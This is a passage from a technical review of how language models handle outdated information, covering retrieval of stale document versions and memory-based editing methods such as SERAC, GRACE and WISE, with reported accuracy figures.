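
For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposedly answering. The models rarely changed their answers enough. If the prompt also included the date the guidance stopped applying, the 72-billion-weight Qwen model gave the right answer for both answering dates in all 50 cases. The 70-billion-weight Llama model did so in 47 cases when that information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. A developer who can't delete an old document should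 therefore mark it as no longer valid rather than rely on its date.

Search often returns the old version of a document because it resembles the new one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions match a question about the policy almost equally well. The paper cites an earlier system, VersionRAG, which tracks versions and answered 90% of questions about changing documents correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

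*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem with current and past versions of Wikipedia articles. The first five search results included a current version for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. Giving preference to newer pages reduced the share of questions with an outdated version to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current version to 70%.

Including both versions in the prompt also made answers worse. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answered 93.0% of questions correctly when it read the current passage and two irrelevant ones. Replacing one of the irrelevant passages with an outdated one lowered accuracy to 81.1% and raised the share of wrong or misleading answers from 4.3% to 14.1%. Sorting the passages from newest to oldest helped this model, but a small Qwen model did better with the newest last. Developers therefore have to test the order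 on the model they plan to use.

### SERAC, GRACE and WISE

Some editing methods store corrections separately from the model and apply them only to relevant questions. These methods can fail by applying a correction to an unrelated question or by not applying it to a relevant one.

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces SERAC, which stores each correction as text. A classifier estimates the probability that a new question falls within the scope of each stored correction. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second, smaller model answers using that correction. Otherwise, the original model answers.

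The classifier recognised 98.5% of simple rewordings, but only 85.5% of harder questions that depended on the correction, such as whether an earlier answer was now false. When it misses such a question, the user gets the old answer. It left alone 96.7% of unaffected questions that looked similar. Failing to leave one alone is more damaging, because the small model was right on only 4.2% of these questions. On a fact-checking task, the classifier left alone only 70.6% of the difficult unaffected claims. Sentences that differ only in a number, such as 105,000 deaths and 111,000 deaths, are hard to separate.

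GRACE, from Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, stores activations instead of text. For each correction, it saves the activations that enter a chosen layer as a key $k_i$, and trains a value $v_i$ that makes the model produce the right answer. When a new question produces activations $h$, the output of the layer is

$$\begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } d(h, k_i) < \epsilon_i \\ f(h) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

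where $k_i$ is the nearest key, $d$ is distance, $\epsilon_i$ is the radius within which the correction applies, and $f$ is the original layer. If two corrections with different answers lie too close together, GRACE shrinks each radius to half the distance between them.

In an invented example, the stored question is "Who is the UK prime minister?" The rewording "Who leads the British government?" is 1.5 units away, while "Who is the UK finance minister?" is 0.9 units away. With a radius of 0.5, the rewording still gets the old answer. A radius of 2 fixes this, but GRACE also returns the prime minister's name for the finance question. No radius gives the right answer to both questions.

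WISE, from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, makes a copy $W'$ of one MLP weight matrix $W$ and writes the corrections into the copy. If $a$ is the list of activations that enters the matrix, WISE uses the copy when

$$\lVert a(W' - W) \rVert_2 > \epsilon$$

WISE uses the copy when the edits would change the layer's output by more than a threshold. It sets this threshold to the smallest change for any question it has stored. Training increases the change for edited questions and reduces it for unrelated ones. If WISE mistakenly uses the copy for an unrelated question, the edited weights may damage the answer, much as an ordinary weight edit could.

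Wang and colleagues compared the three approaches on a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model after 1,000 edits. They replaced SERAC with DEFER, a simplified relative.

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFER | 3% | 3% | 74% |
| GRACE | 93% | 8% | 100% |
| WISE | 77% | 72% | 100% |

GRACE retained its corrections but rarely applied them to reworded questions. WISE did much better on those, but both methods did far worse in Yang and colleagues' realistic test. That test put an instruction before each question, which probably moved the model's activations outside the radius within which GRACE applies a correction.

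### Stating the correction in the prompt

The simplest alternative is to put the new fact in the prompt and let the original model use it. Mitchell and colleagues tested this in 2022 with SERAC's classifier, so the methods differed only in which model read the correction. SERAC succeeded 98.6% of the time and the prompt only 48.7%. But the original model had 770 million weights, and current models follow statements in the prompt far more reliably, as Jeripity Venkata's results show. Pohl and colleagues also found prompting slightly better than MEMIT at producing new facts. Mitchell's comparison is therefore weak evidence against using prompts now.

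When Jeripity Venkata showed a model its own earlier answer before the contradictory sentence, the share of responses that followed the sentence fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. Well-known facts were harder to override in this test. Telling the models to use their own knowledge reduced the share much further, to between 6% and 71% depending on the model. A correction should therefore come before the model answers, with an instruction to rely on it.

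If the list of corrections is long, the system must decide which ones to include for each question, as SERAC must. An irrelevant correction may do less harm in a prompt than in GRACE, which replaces the layer's output, because the model can ignore text in a prompt, though it does not always do so. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study in which added context, even when irrelevant, made six models disregard their trained answers in more than 60% of cases.

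A relevant correction may fail if the old statement remains beside it. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports that models often repeated an outdated fact even when the correction was in the same prompt. Where possible, a developer should replace the old text instead of adding a correction after it.
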